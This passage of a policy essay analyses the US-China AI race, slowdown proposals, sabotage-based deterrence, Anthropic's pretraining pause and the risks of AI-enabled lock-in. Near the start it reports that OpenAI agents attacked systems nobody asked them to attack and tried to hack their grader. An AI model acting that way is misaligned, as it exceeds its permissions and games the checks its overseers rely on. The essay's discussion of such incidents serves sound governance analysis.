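Amodei himself called for such a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

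Amodei's essay set a limit on how far democracies should slow down alone, which Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, summarises as the size of the American lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei feared that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, he thought they could dominate democracies militarily.

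The word "carefully" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, in which Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may still be more careful than Chinese ones. But the case for a responsible leader depends on their being careful enough, and the incidents are evidence against that.

In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he applauded a new hotline on which the two governments could report AI incidents. At the end of 2026, he therefore supported both a lead and limited cooperation. He gave direct dealings with Beijing more weight than he had in the June essay, which concentrated on the coalition.

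### How much time the lead could buy

Anyone who wants to use a lead to work on safety needs to know how long it is. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. A lead of several months would be well short of the 12 to 24 months the company wants. In July, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that the model's developer, Moonshot AI, was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

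Published models give only a rough idea of the gap. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories increasingly withhold their best models, and American companies also have powerful unreleased models. The true lead could therefore be shorter or longer than it looks.

Simple arithmetic shows what a lead of a few months can buy. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, both sides have been advancing at the same speed, and the leader now cuts its speed to a fraction *s* of the rival's. The rival catches up after

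*L* / (1 − *s*) months

If the lead were three months, for example, the leader could stop for three months or run at half speed for six. Either would use up the lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A three-month lead would provide a quarter of one extra year, and a six-month lead would provide half. The rest would have to come from lengthening the lead or from persuading China to slow down too.

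The calculation assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's, which may be too pessimistic. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that learns from American models will progress more slowly if those models stop improving, so the United States could probably slow down somewhat more than the calculation suggests and still stay ahead.

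A short lead can also be valuable if people can fix the problem that creates the danger. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It reports that the developers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If attackers have to wait another six months for a comparable model, defenders can do a great deal in that time. The value of a short lead is less clear for loss of control, because nobody knows how much work that problem will take to solve.

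### Whether the leader would spend it

The United States can use its lead over China to pause development only if its companies act together or the government makes them. An American developer that pauses alone for three months may stay ahead of China but lose its customers to another American developer. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

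Advocates can point to some restraint. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, and in November 2026 Amodei described further voluntary steps towards the rules he wants for the whole industry. But a company that already worries about safety is the most likely to show restraint. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would consider a safety regime important, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. They also report that critics of regulation, including the administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Leaders will never use their lead to slow down for safety if they treat a small lead as a reason to hurry and a large one as proof that hurrying works.

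Faster progress makes this problem worse. If AI development becomes twice as fast, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before. The leader's military advantage grows, but its safety researchers still have only three months. The lead can therefore become more tempting to exploit without becoming more useful for safety, unless AI systems also speed up safety work.

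### Whether arriving first brings dominance

Aschenbrenner expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the others. Amodei made a more cautious version of this argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage because AI systems can help make even smarter ones. Anthropic adds that computing power lets a company run more experiments, which lead to better methods, so an advantage in chips can grow into an advantage in knowledge. But it expects a continuing contest with no finish line, in which adoption and worldwide sales matter as well as the quality of the best model.

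In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to carry out an extremely complex operation that it could never fully test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect important computers from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb. A perfect missile defence would face similar problems. Fearon concludes that even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

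He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine trust within a society. In that case, how quickly dangerous capabilities spread matters more than which great power develops AGI first.

Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too quick to dismiss superintelligence. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot now conceive of. They answer that a danger can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also cite a comparison between people facing a superintelligence and gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't support any particular prediction. If people cannot tell what a superintelligence could do, they also cannot know whether the country that builds it first will dominate the others,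 or even be able to control the superintelligence.

Limits on physical production support Fearon's position over the next few years. Bauschard points out that even with a better model, a country needs minerals, energy, factories and trained engineers to produce drones. An AI system might design a missile defence in a week, but a country only a few months ahead would be unlikely to finish building it before its rival had a similar system. This argument is weaker if the lead lasts for years or AI transforms manufacturing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a small lead may not be enough and that theft or sabotage can shorten a long one. These doubts also apply best to the current lead.

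The only comparable case, the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, gives mixed evidence. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The monopoly didn't stop the Soviets from blockading Berlin in 1948, and it ended with their first nuclear test the next year. So a four-year lead brought neither dominance nor a safety agreement. But America had few bombs at first and never tried to use them to force the Soviets to disarm. A superintelligence might be a far greater advantage, and another government might be less restrained.

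Fearon's argument weakens the case for an American lead in one respect. If nuclear weapons would keep the United States from dominating China, they would also keep China from dominating the United States, and coming second would be less disastrous. Countries without nuclear weapons would be in more danger. For example, a modest Chinese advantage in drones and cyberattacks could put Taiwan at risk.

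A government doesn't need the best AI in the world to control its own people. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. If models that capable can make a regime permanent, a two-year American lead would only delay that outcome in China. The lead could prevent a worldwide dictatorship led by Beijing, but it would protect people in China only if the leading countries used the time to change what the Chinese government did.

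### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed preventing a bid for dominance through deterrence, rather than through a treaty or an American victory. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would watch the other's AI projects and sabotage any that seemed likely to give its owner decisive power. The sabotage could begin with secret cyberattacks and, as a last resort, include strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter both sides from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

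Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the United States and China were already in this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They warned that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite sabotage. They wanted the United States to remain competitive in AI and to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. They also suggested building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

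The main objection is that sabotage is a much less dependable threat than nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and submarines can survive it and retaliate. But a government might not notice that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and a cyberattack might cause only a short delay. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue against the strategy in a 2025 article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive war also make the threat of strikes on data centres less believable.

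Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A government planning a secret dash for superintelligence would have to consider that spies might discover it and that years of work might be lost. How much doubt is enough depends on the prize. Let *V* be the value of a successful dash, *C* the cost of a failed one, and *d* the chance that the rival detects and stops it. If abandoning the dash is worth zero, the threat deters when

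*d* > *V* / (*V* + *C*)

If the prize and the cost are equal, a detection rate just over 50% is enough to deter. If the prize is nine times the cost, the rate must exceed 90%. The threat is therefore weakest against a government that expects complete dominance, the one it is most important to stop. A willingness to bomb data centres raises the cost, *C*, but also makes war more likely if deterrence fails.

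A state can also try to avert attacks on its AGI project, and Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, describes three ways to do so. It can harden or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival through transparency or by sharing technology. Hardening and retaliation would weaken the sabotage threat that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on. So would the better security that American companies need to protect their lead from theft. Mueller notes that retaliation is difficult when attacks are secret, since the victim may not know whom to blame.

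The Cold War superpowers faced a similar problem with missile defences, which they limited by treaty so that each would remain vulnerable. Stable deterrence by sabotage might need a comparable understanding about which AI projects each side would tolerate and how far each could protect its own. Deterrence would then depend on some of the cooperation it was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How a lead looks from Beijing

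An American lead that looks defensive in Washington can look very different in China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the Chinese commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admitted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiang's complaint describes Amodei's position fairly accurately, although state media have their own reasons for such criticism.

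An American lead in AI can create a security dilemma. If China expects the lead to become permanent, it has reason to spend more on AI, steal American models or act before it is too late. Bauschard calls this a closing window and cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could make the existing dispute over the island more dangerous.

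Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Telling them apart is difficult with AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection on the AGI race, point out that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. The United States can say that its lead is for safety and defence, but the same models could help it attack China.

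Advocates of a lead reply that weakness can invite aggression. British and French concessions in the 1930s failed to satisfy Hitler, and a China with better AI might be more willing to attack Taiwan or American infrastructure. The danger is particularly clear in cyberspace, where a country has no deterrent comparable to a hidden fleet of nuclear submarines. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had developed a model like Mythos Preview first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American systems.

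This is a strong reason to avoid falling behind, and even Bauschard agrees that democracies need enough capability to defend themselves. It is a weaker reason to seek a lead of one or two years. Deterrence requires the ability to resist or retaliate, which a country can have while roughly level with its rival. A larger lead adds security mainly if China would attack a rival that was only its equal, but it makes an attack more likely if China mainly fears being dominated. China's authoritarianism does not settle which is true, since a government can repress its own people without wanting to conquer others.

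The effect on bargaining is just as uncertain. Anthropic says the prospects for productive talks are best when America has a large advantage. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) agree that pressure may be necessary, but they don't expect China to accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. A lead can therefore give the United States something to bargain with, if it is willing to give up some of that lead. If American leaders regard any loss of the lead as a grave danger, they will have little to offer.

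## The view that other things decide the outcome

Some people may welcome cooperation between the great powers but expect the long-term future to depend more on which technologies are possible, whether researchers can make AI safe, or what companies and governments do on their own. They doubt an assumption shared by people who want an agreement with China and people who want an American lead, which is that the future depends largely on how the great powers deal with each other.

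### Technologies that arrive sooner or later

If people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, an agreement not to build something can only postpone it. That premise is the technological completion conjecture, which in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) assumes that scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. In the 2014 lecture that set out his signposts, he worded the condition as "unless civilization collapses".

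He compared research to pouring sand into a large box. The sand piles up first where it is poured, but if the pouring continues, it fills the whole box. Similarly, a government that refuses to fund a technology may delay it, but general progress in instruments and scientific understanding keeps making the technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort succeeds.

Bostrom allowed that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but always too difficult to develop. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence that every country obeyed would be an example. The conjecture can't prove that such a ban would fail, because anyone who accepts it already assumes that no ban lasts forever. The history of arms agreements is better evidence about whether the ban would fail.

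The conjecture also includes no timeline. If the United States and China prevented anyone from building superintelligence for fifty years, the conjecture could still be true, and researchers would have had fifty more years to learn how to control superintelligence. Even the condition that civilisation doesn't collapse depends partly on cooperation, since a nuclear war between great powers could cause a collapse.

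If people can choose only the order in which dangerous technologies arrive, it matters which comes first. In the lecture, Bostrom preferred to face superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help with those of superintelligence. He added that someone who expected nanotechnology to cause extinction soon might want to try AI as early as possible.

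Delay therefore increases risk if the postponed technology would have removed other dangers. If superintelligence would end all other existential risks, and these total 0.1% a year, postponing it by ten years adds about one percentage point of risk. The delay is worthwhile if ten years of preparation reduce the danger from superintelligence itself by more than that, for example from 10% to 8%.

The conjecture counts against permanent prohibition, but not against cooperation to develop technologies in a safer order or gain time to prepare. If a technology's danger depends heavily on how well people have prepared for it, the long-term future could depend greatly on cooperation even if every technology is eventually developed.

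### Competition and technological determinism

Bostrom's conjecture does not explain why people would develop a technology that many of them fear. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, looked for an answer in his academic work on technological determinism. This is a family of views that technology follows a path people do little to choose and changes their societies whether they like it or not. He explained his position in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

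Between the 1960s and the 1980s, some scholars wrote about technology almost as if it had a will of its own. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied particular inventions closely. They found many dead ends, people with competing aims, and no reason the bicycle had to look the way it does. Dafoe thinks their methods suited the study of such details but could not explain large patterns. In one such pattern, Germany and Japan recovered from the Second World War in less than a decade and returned to their earlier paths of economic growth. In another, the density of transistors on computer chips has risen so steadily that people could predict it years ahead.

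Dafoe's explanation is competition between groups. Many groups may choose to ignore a new technology, but if one uses it to gain a military or economic advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. An old reply to determinists is that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe accepts this and adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

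Milner and Solstad make a similar argument about states in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, so stronger competition makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption. Their argument is about the spread of technology, most of which states get from abroad, and leaves open whether competition also determines what people invent.

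In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) insists that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He thinks new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation can change that direction by rewarding some uses and punishing others. His view is closer to Dafoe's than it sounds, because both blame competition. Karpf means competition for customers and investors. A national law can change the terms of that competition for every company in the country, but no legislature can do the same for both the United States and China.

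Dafoe's argument can also support the case for cooperation. If competition pushes states to adopt a technology, a state that holds back alone will be under pressure to follow its rivals. If two states hold back together and can verify it, they relieve much of that pressure on each other. Competition would still come from companies and other countries, so an agreement between two governments might be too narrow. But on Dafoe's account, the strength of competition is one of the few things that could change which technologies people adopt, so the outcome depends more on cooperation.

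Cooperation between major powers may be hard to influence, because the competition that makes an agreement valuable also makes it hard to reach and tempting to break. Dafoe advises people to work where their efforts will have a lasting effect, not where the rest of the system will push back just as hard. That could be a reason to avoid great-power diplomacy. But he also thinks a great deal depends, in crises and other pivotal moments, on the ideas and character of a few people, which is why he joined DeepMind to advise its leaders. If he is right, an outsider might have little influence over relations between Washington and Beijing for years and then a lot for a few weeks.

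### The technical problem

Even if governments agreed to cooperate, engineers would still need a way to control a superintelligence. Without a reliable method, a joint American and Chinese project could lose control of one as easily as a national project could. Such a method would help any developer that used it, however bad relations were between the two governments.

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik judged that technical research probably had higher expected value than work on cooperation. He was thinking of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was studying how to make advanced AI safe. He suggested cooperation, a more mainstream cause, mainly for donors who did not want to fund MIRI. He did not expect to find cheap ways to promote world peace, because so many people already want it, but he thought nuclear non-proliferation was short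 of money even compared with charities that fight poverty.

Tomasik's judgement is about leverage, and he offered no calculation to support it. He last revised the essay in February 2016, when AI safety was a small field and few governments took superintelligence seriously. There is now more technical work, which may make each extra researcher less valuable, but researchers also have much better systems to study.

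The usual reply is that cooperation buys time for technical research. Suppose researchers need *N* more years to learn how to control superintelligence. Without an agreement, somebody will build it in *T* years, and an agreement would add *D* years. The extra time decides the outcome only if

*T* < *N* ≤ *T* + *D*

Suppose researchers have two years without an agreement (*T*) and an agreement would add five (*D*). The agreement determines whether they finish in time if the research takes between two and seven years (*N*). If it takes one year, they will finish without the agreement, and if it takes twenty, they will be too late even with it. Technical research reduces *N*, so in this simple model a project that saves one year of work is worth as much as an agreement that adds one year.

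The value of an extra year also depends on when it comes. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks current models are far more informative, so he now expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly.

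Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, thinks *N* is much larger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks researchers need, so he concludes that international coordination is probably necessary.

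Developers must also be willing to use a safety method once it exists. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) imagine algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A company in a close race would fall behind if it adopted them alone, so the paper argues for regulation that gives all companies a reason to switch together. If safe methods turn out to be almost as efficient as the alternatives, developers could adopt them without this coordination.

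The technical argument is therefore strongest as advice about where people can do the most good, since a talented engineer can probably do more for AI safety in a laboratory than in diplomacy. It is weaker as an argument that the outcome doesn't depend on cooperation, because the future could depend both on solving the technical problem and on having time to solve it, which cooperation might provide.

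### What one company can do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei is hopeful about what developers can achieve by themselves. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully they train a system, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and believes people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

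Amodei hopes that a careful company will change its competitors. Other companies can copy the safety methods it publishes. He also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He calls this process a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

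Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful building will be enough. He adds that Anthropic's strategy leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. The recruiting method is also unlikely to have much effect in China unless Chinese companies compete with Anthropic for the same people.

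Amodei doesn't rely on example alone. He proposes an American law with five parts:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
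- The government can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Lifland welcomes most of this, but has more confidence in limiting the computing power that companies devote to AI research than in blocking models based on their capabilities. None of the five parts needs China's consent. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, but Lifland notes that he rarely mentions this and seems to think a domestic slowdown could be enough.

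### How much time a company can buy alone

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against model theft, and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

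Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

The day after the announcement, Lifland reported that the AI Futures Project's model gave a median estimate of two to three days for the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is short because Anthropic is continuing its other research and can improve its methods while the training run is on hold.

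Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate what waits of this kind would achieve. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
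|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

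These forecasts are uncertain, and the two sources are not independent because they share a model. Lifland's figures for the longer waits also assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, the differences between the measures are informative. Delaying one training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 5 to 7% of that time. At that rate, Anthropic would need more than a hundred such delays to gain a year. A 14-day wait does more because it applies to every new model and slows the use of AI to build better AI. But even a 60-day wait would gain much less than the year or two Amodei wants.

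In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In his view, Anthropic is offering to slow to about 85 but needs to stop.

The two-to-three-day estimate measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six more weeks of work on security and alignment could still make Anthropic's next model safer, which was the purpose of the delay. That is a real benefit if most of the danger comes from companies being careless with their own models. But if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence and learning how will take years, delaying one training run barely changes the time available, because the company and its competitors carry on with their research in the meantime.

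### How much time a country can buy alone

A government can slow all of its country's companies at once. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could do this now with almost no preparation. The simplest of their four proposals is a temporary pause, during which companies might have to devote all their computing power to running existing models. A more flexible rule might reserve 70% of computing power for serving customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5% for everything else.

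They also propose making companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. In the long run, they would prefer to limit the risk itself, with outside assessors checking that companies stay below a ceiling, such as a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that ceiling for a year would run a total risk of about 11%, which is hard to call very small.

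If the United States slows down alone and China keeps advancing at the same speed, the slowdown can add no more time than the length of the American lead. Amodei wrote in November that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could usually gain less than a year. It could gain more if Chinese companies slowed down too. Lifland and colleagues expect this to happen to some extent, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

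This might provide the one extra year at the low end of Amodei's range, but not the many years that Lifland thinks researchers need. They therefore disagree about China largely because they disagree about how hard the technical problem is. If a year is enough, careful American companies and good domestic laws could remove much of the danger from AI without an agreement. If researchers need five or ten years, the outcome probably depends on whether China also slows down.

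Many people inside the industry doubt that anyone can slow down alone for long. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026 signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. One signatory commented that it "works only if it is done internationally".

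Acting alone can also be a first step towards an agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

Time may be too short for diplomacy to come first. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) estimates a roughly even chance that superintelligence arrives by perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He recommends that people without technical skills persuade companies to slow down voluntarily and lobby California to require it. He would add lobbying the federal government if a much more serious AI incident occurred. He wants results within 6 to 12 months, and a treaty could easily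 take longer to negotiate. The best opportunities for action may therefore be with AI companies and California's government at first. But unless China joined it, a pause won this way could last only about as long as the American lead, so the outcome could later depend on China.

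## The view that close cooperation could do lasting harm

Some people agree that relations between the great powers could decide the long-term future, and worry about close cooperation for that reason. An agreement that reliably stops every country from building a dangerous technology has to give someone the power to stop them. That power could outlast the danger or be used for other purposes.

Critics fear four different outcomes:

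- A world government could turn into a permanent tyranny.
- Worldwide rules could spread one mistake everywhere and end the competition that helps societies correct their mistakes.
- Two governments could use an agreement to protect themselves against their own citizens and other states.
- Joint research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, or hand them to a careless partner.

A hotline for AI accidents carries almost none of these dangers, and a world government could carry all of them.

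### Why totalitarian regimes have not lasted

The economist Bryan Caplan set out the case about tyranny in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Totalitarian governments try to remake how people think and behave, and Caplan reports that they killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Nazi Germany fell after less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asked whether it was inevitable or lucky that totalitarianism in these countries did not last long.

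Caplan concluded that totalitarian rule in Germany, the Soviet Union and China ended largely through luck. Only military defeat removed Hitler, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their regimes were most secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders no longer wanted to accept the harm the old policies caused. Caplan thinks they lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off from the outside world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it falls behind its rivals and may eventually be too weak to resist them.

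Caplan expected a world government to begin democratically, perhaps after regional unions like the European Union had merged over centuries, or because people believed some threats were too big for countries to handle separately. But if it later became totalitarian, its leaders would have no freer country to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without any other country overtaking it.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He acknowledged that these are guesses, but they allow a rough estimate of the risk from political unification. An agreement that made a single world state one percentage point more likely would raise the risk of lasting totalitarianism by about a quarter of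 a percentage point. Someone who thinks lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction should accept that increase if the agreement reduces the risk of extinction by more. Caplan agreed that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he also thought that people often exaggerate the need for drastic action.

Caplan's argument applies to an authority that can overrule states. Accident warnings and treaties that countries can leave don't create one, but an international agency with power to punish any country might be a step towards one. Caplan's example was a global environmental agency, which he thought would end up running much of its members' economic policy. But the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems* that some problems too big for one nation don't require a world government, because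 a few major powers can solve them together.

### How AI could make a regime permanent

Caplan expected future technology to help totalitarian regimes with succession. Brain scans could expose secret doubters in the ruling party, and life extension could keep a dictator in office for centuries. He worried less about better surveillance, because these regimes already had little trouble controlling ordinary people.

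Even dictators depend on supporters who may desert them, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Loyal AI systems could remove that dependence by replacing soldiers and officials, and the regime could keep replacing those systems with new copies of the same model.

A dominant power might be able to make a constitution last indefinitely, according to William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it control over the police and armed forces. It would also store copies of the original AGI in several places. As the working systems learned and changed, a stored copy could check whether their goals had drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the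 ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

A regime could use AI to lock in its rule only if developers can reliably give AI the goals they intend. If they can't, a would-be dictator is likely to lose control of it too. Lock-in by a human regime is therefore a greater danger if AI turns out to be controllable, but in that case the argument for cooperation is also weaker.

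A society can be locked in and still change. MacAskill uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who say that a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, an event that settles whether China or the United States becomes dominant could be a lock-in, even if the winner's government later changes a great deal.

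Institutions can be hard to change even without AI. As van der Merwe and Hadshar recount in *Research note on the UN Charter*, France became a permanent member of the Security Council largely because Churchill wanted another European power to balance American influence, and the French needed persuading to accept. Eighty years later, France still has its veto, and the Charter cannot be amended without its consent. An agreement on AI written in a hurry could include similarly accidental provisions, with much larger consequences.

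### One mistake everywhere

Robin Hanson's objection applies even to a world government that never becomes a tyranny. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak governance may be a big reason societies have competed so much, and that this competition has driven cultural evolution. Stronger governance could let societies function with less competition, so harmful customs might survive longer. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson also objects to MacAskill's wish for a central power that could halt change for a while and limit competition between values.

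Suppose the world consists of five independent blocs, each with a 10% chance of adopting a ruinous policy. If each policy ruins only the bloc that adopts it, the chance that all five are ruined is one in 100,000. A world government with the same chance of error would have a 10% chance of ruining everyone. But if one bloc's mistake could destroy the whole world, as the release of an engineered pathogen might, the risk would be 41% with five blocs and 10% with a world government.

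Central control therefore helps against dangers that cross borders but makes things worse where separate societies could have learned from each other's failures. In practice, governments copy each other's mistakes, so separation protects them less than the calculation suggests.

Separate states also give people somewhere to go if their government treats them badly. Somin argues in an essay for the Cato Institute that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet". Caplan similarly argues that governments have more reason to treat citizens well when people and capital can leave.

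In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that existing forms of government seem unable to manage a whole world, so a world government would probably not last long. He worries that a better form might succeed, such as futarchy, his proposal to use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed goals. A world futarchy given the goals of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might suppress rivals effectively while civilisation slowly shrank towards extinction.

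Agreements on a single technology leave most competition in place, because countries can still differ in their laws, economies and values. But shared safety standards carry a small version of the danger Hanson describes. If the United States and China relied on the same test for dangerous AI, a flaw in the test could mislead both. They could reduce this danger by agreeing on how much risk to allow but measuring it with different tests.

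### Two governments that protect each other

An agreement could entrench the governments that sign it without creating a world state. Caplan cites George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states fight a permanent war and prop each other up "like three sheaves of corn". Their elites keep believing in the system because they have no free country to compare it with. Caplan concludes that a few totalitarian states could be much more stable together than those of the twentieth century, though each additional independent country would increase the chance that one became free.

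A treaty could provide the same stability without the war. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe commitment technology, meaning AI that makes promises binding. Two countries could each verify that the other's automated forces would obey a treaty, and the treaty could remain in force even if both governments came to regret it. The governments might have good reason to sign, since the treaty could save them from a ruinous war. But their citizens and every other country would have to live with terms they might have had no part in setting.

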